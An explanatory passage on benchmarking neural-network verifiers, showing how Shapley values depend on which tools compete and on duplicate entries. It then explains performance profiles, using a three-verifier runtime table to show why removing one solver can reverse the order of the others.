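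The set of competitors matters just as much. König and colleagues also compared all eight verifiers together, cutting the GPU verifiers' time limit by a factor of 46.9, to about 77 seconds, to match the difference in rental prices. VeriNet's share of the Shapley values on the digit cases fell from 0.32 to 0.03, although it solved the same 1,799 cases. Near-copies can also distort Shapley values. If A and B solve the same 80 cases, each gets 40. If A's developers enter a second copy of A, each of the three tools gets 26.7, so A's developers get 53.3 in total.

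König and colleagues applied the same measures to VNN-COMP 2022 and found that β-CROWN outperformed the other GPU verifiers almost everywhere, with little sign that the others complemented it. They attribute the difference from their own study mainly to the competition's smaller range of networks, 17 compared with 79. Tuning for the competition may also explain the difference.

### Performance profiles

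Researchers who compare optimisation solvers often use performance profiles, which show how close each solver comes to the fastest one. For each case, they divide a solver's runtime by the shortest runtime of any solver in the comparison. The profile is then

ρ(τ) = share of cases on which the solver takes at most τ times as long as the fastest.

At τ = 1, the performance profile is the share of cases where the solver is fastest. As τ grows, it approaches the share of cases the solver can finish at all. Because the profile uses runtime ratios, a few slow cases don't dominate it as they can an average runtime.

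The weakness is that removing one solver can reverse the order of two others. Suppose three verifiers have these runtimes:

| Case | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 30 s | 1 s |
| 2 | 10 s | 30 s | 1 s |
| 3 | 30 s | 10 s | 10 s |

When all three are compared, B is within a factor of two of the fastest on one case and A on none, so B's profile is higher than A's at τ = 2. Without C, A is fastest on the first two cases and B on the third, so A's profile is higher. A was three times as fast as B on the first two cases, but the full comparison didn't show this because C was more than twice as fast as either of them there.

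A profile can therefore show how each verifier compares with the best available one, but it can't reliably show which of the others is second. Drawing a separate profile for each pair solves this problem. A cactus plot avoids it because it uses absolute times, so removing one verifier doesn't change the other curves.
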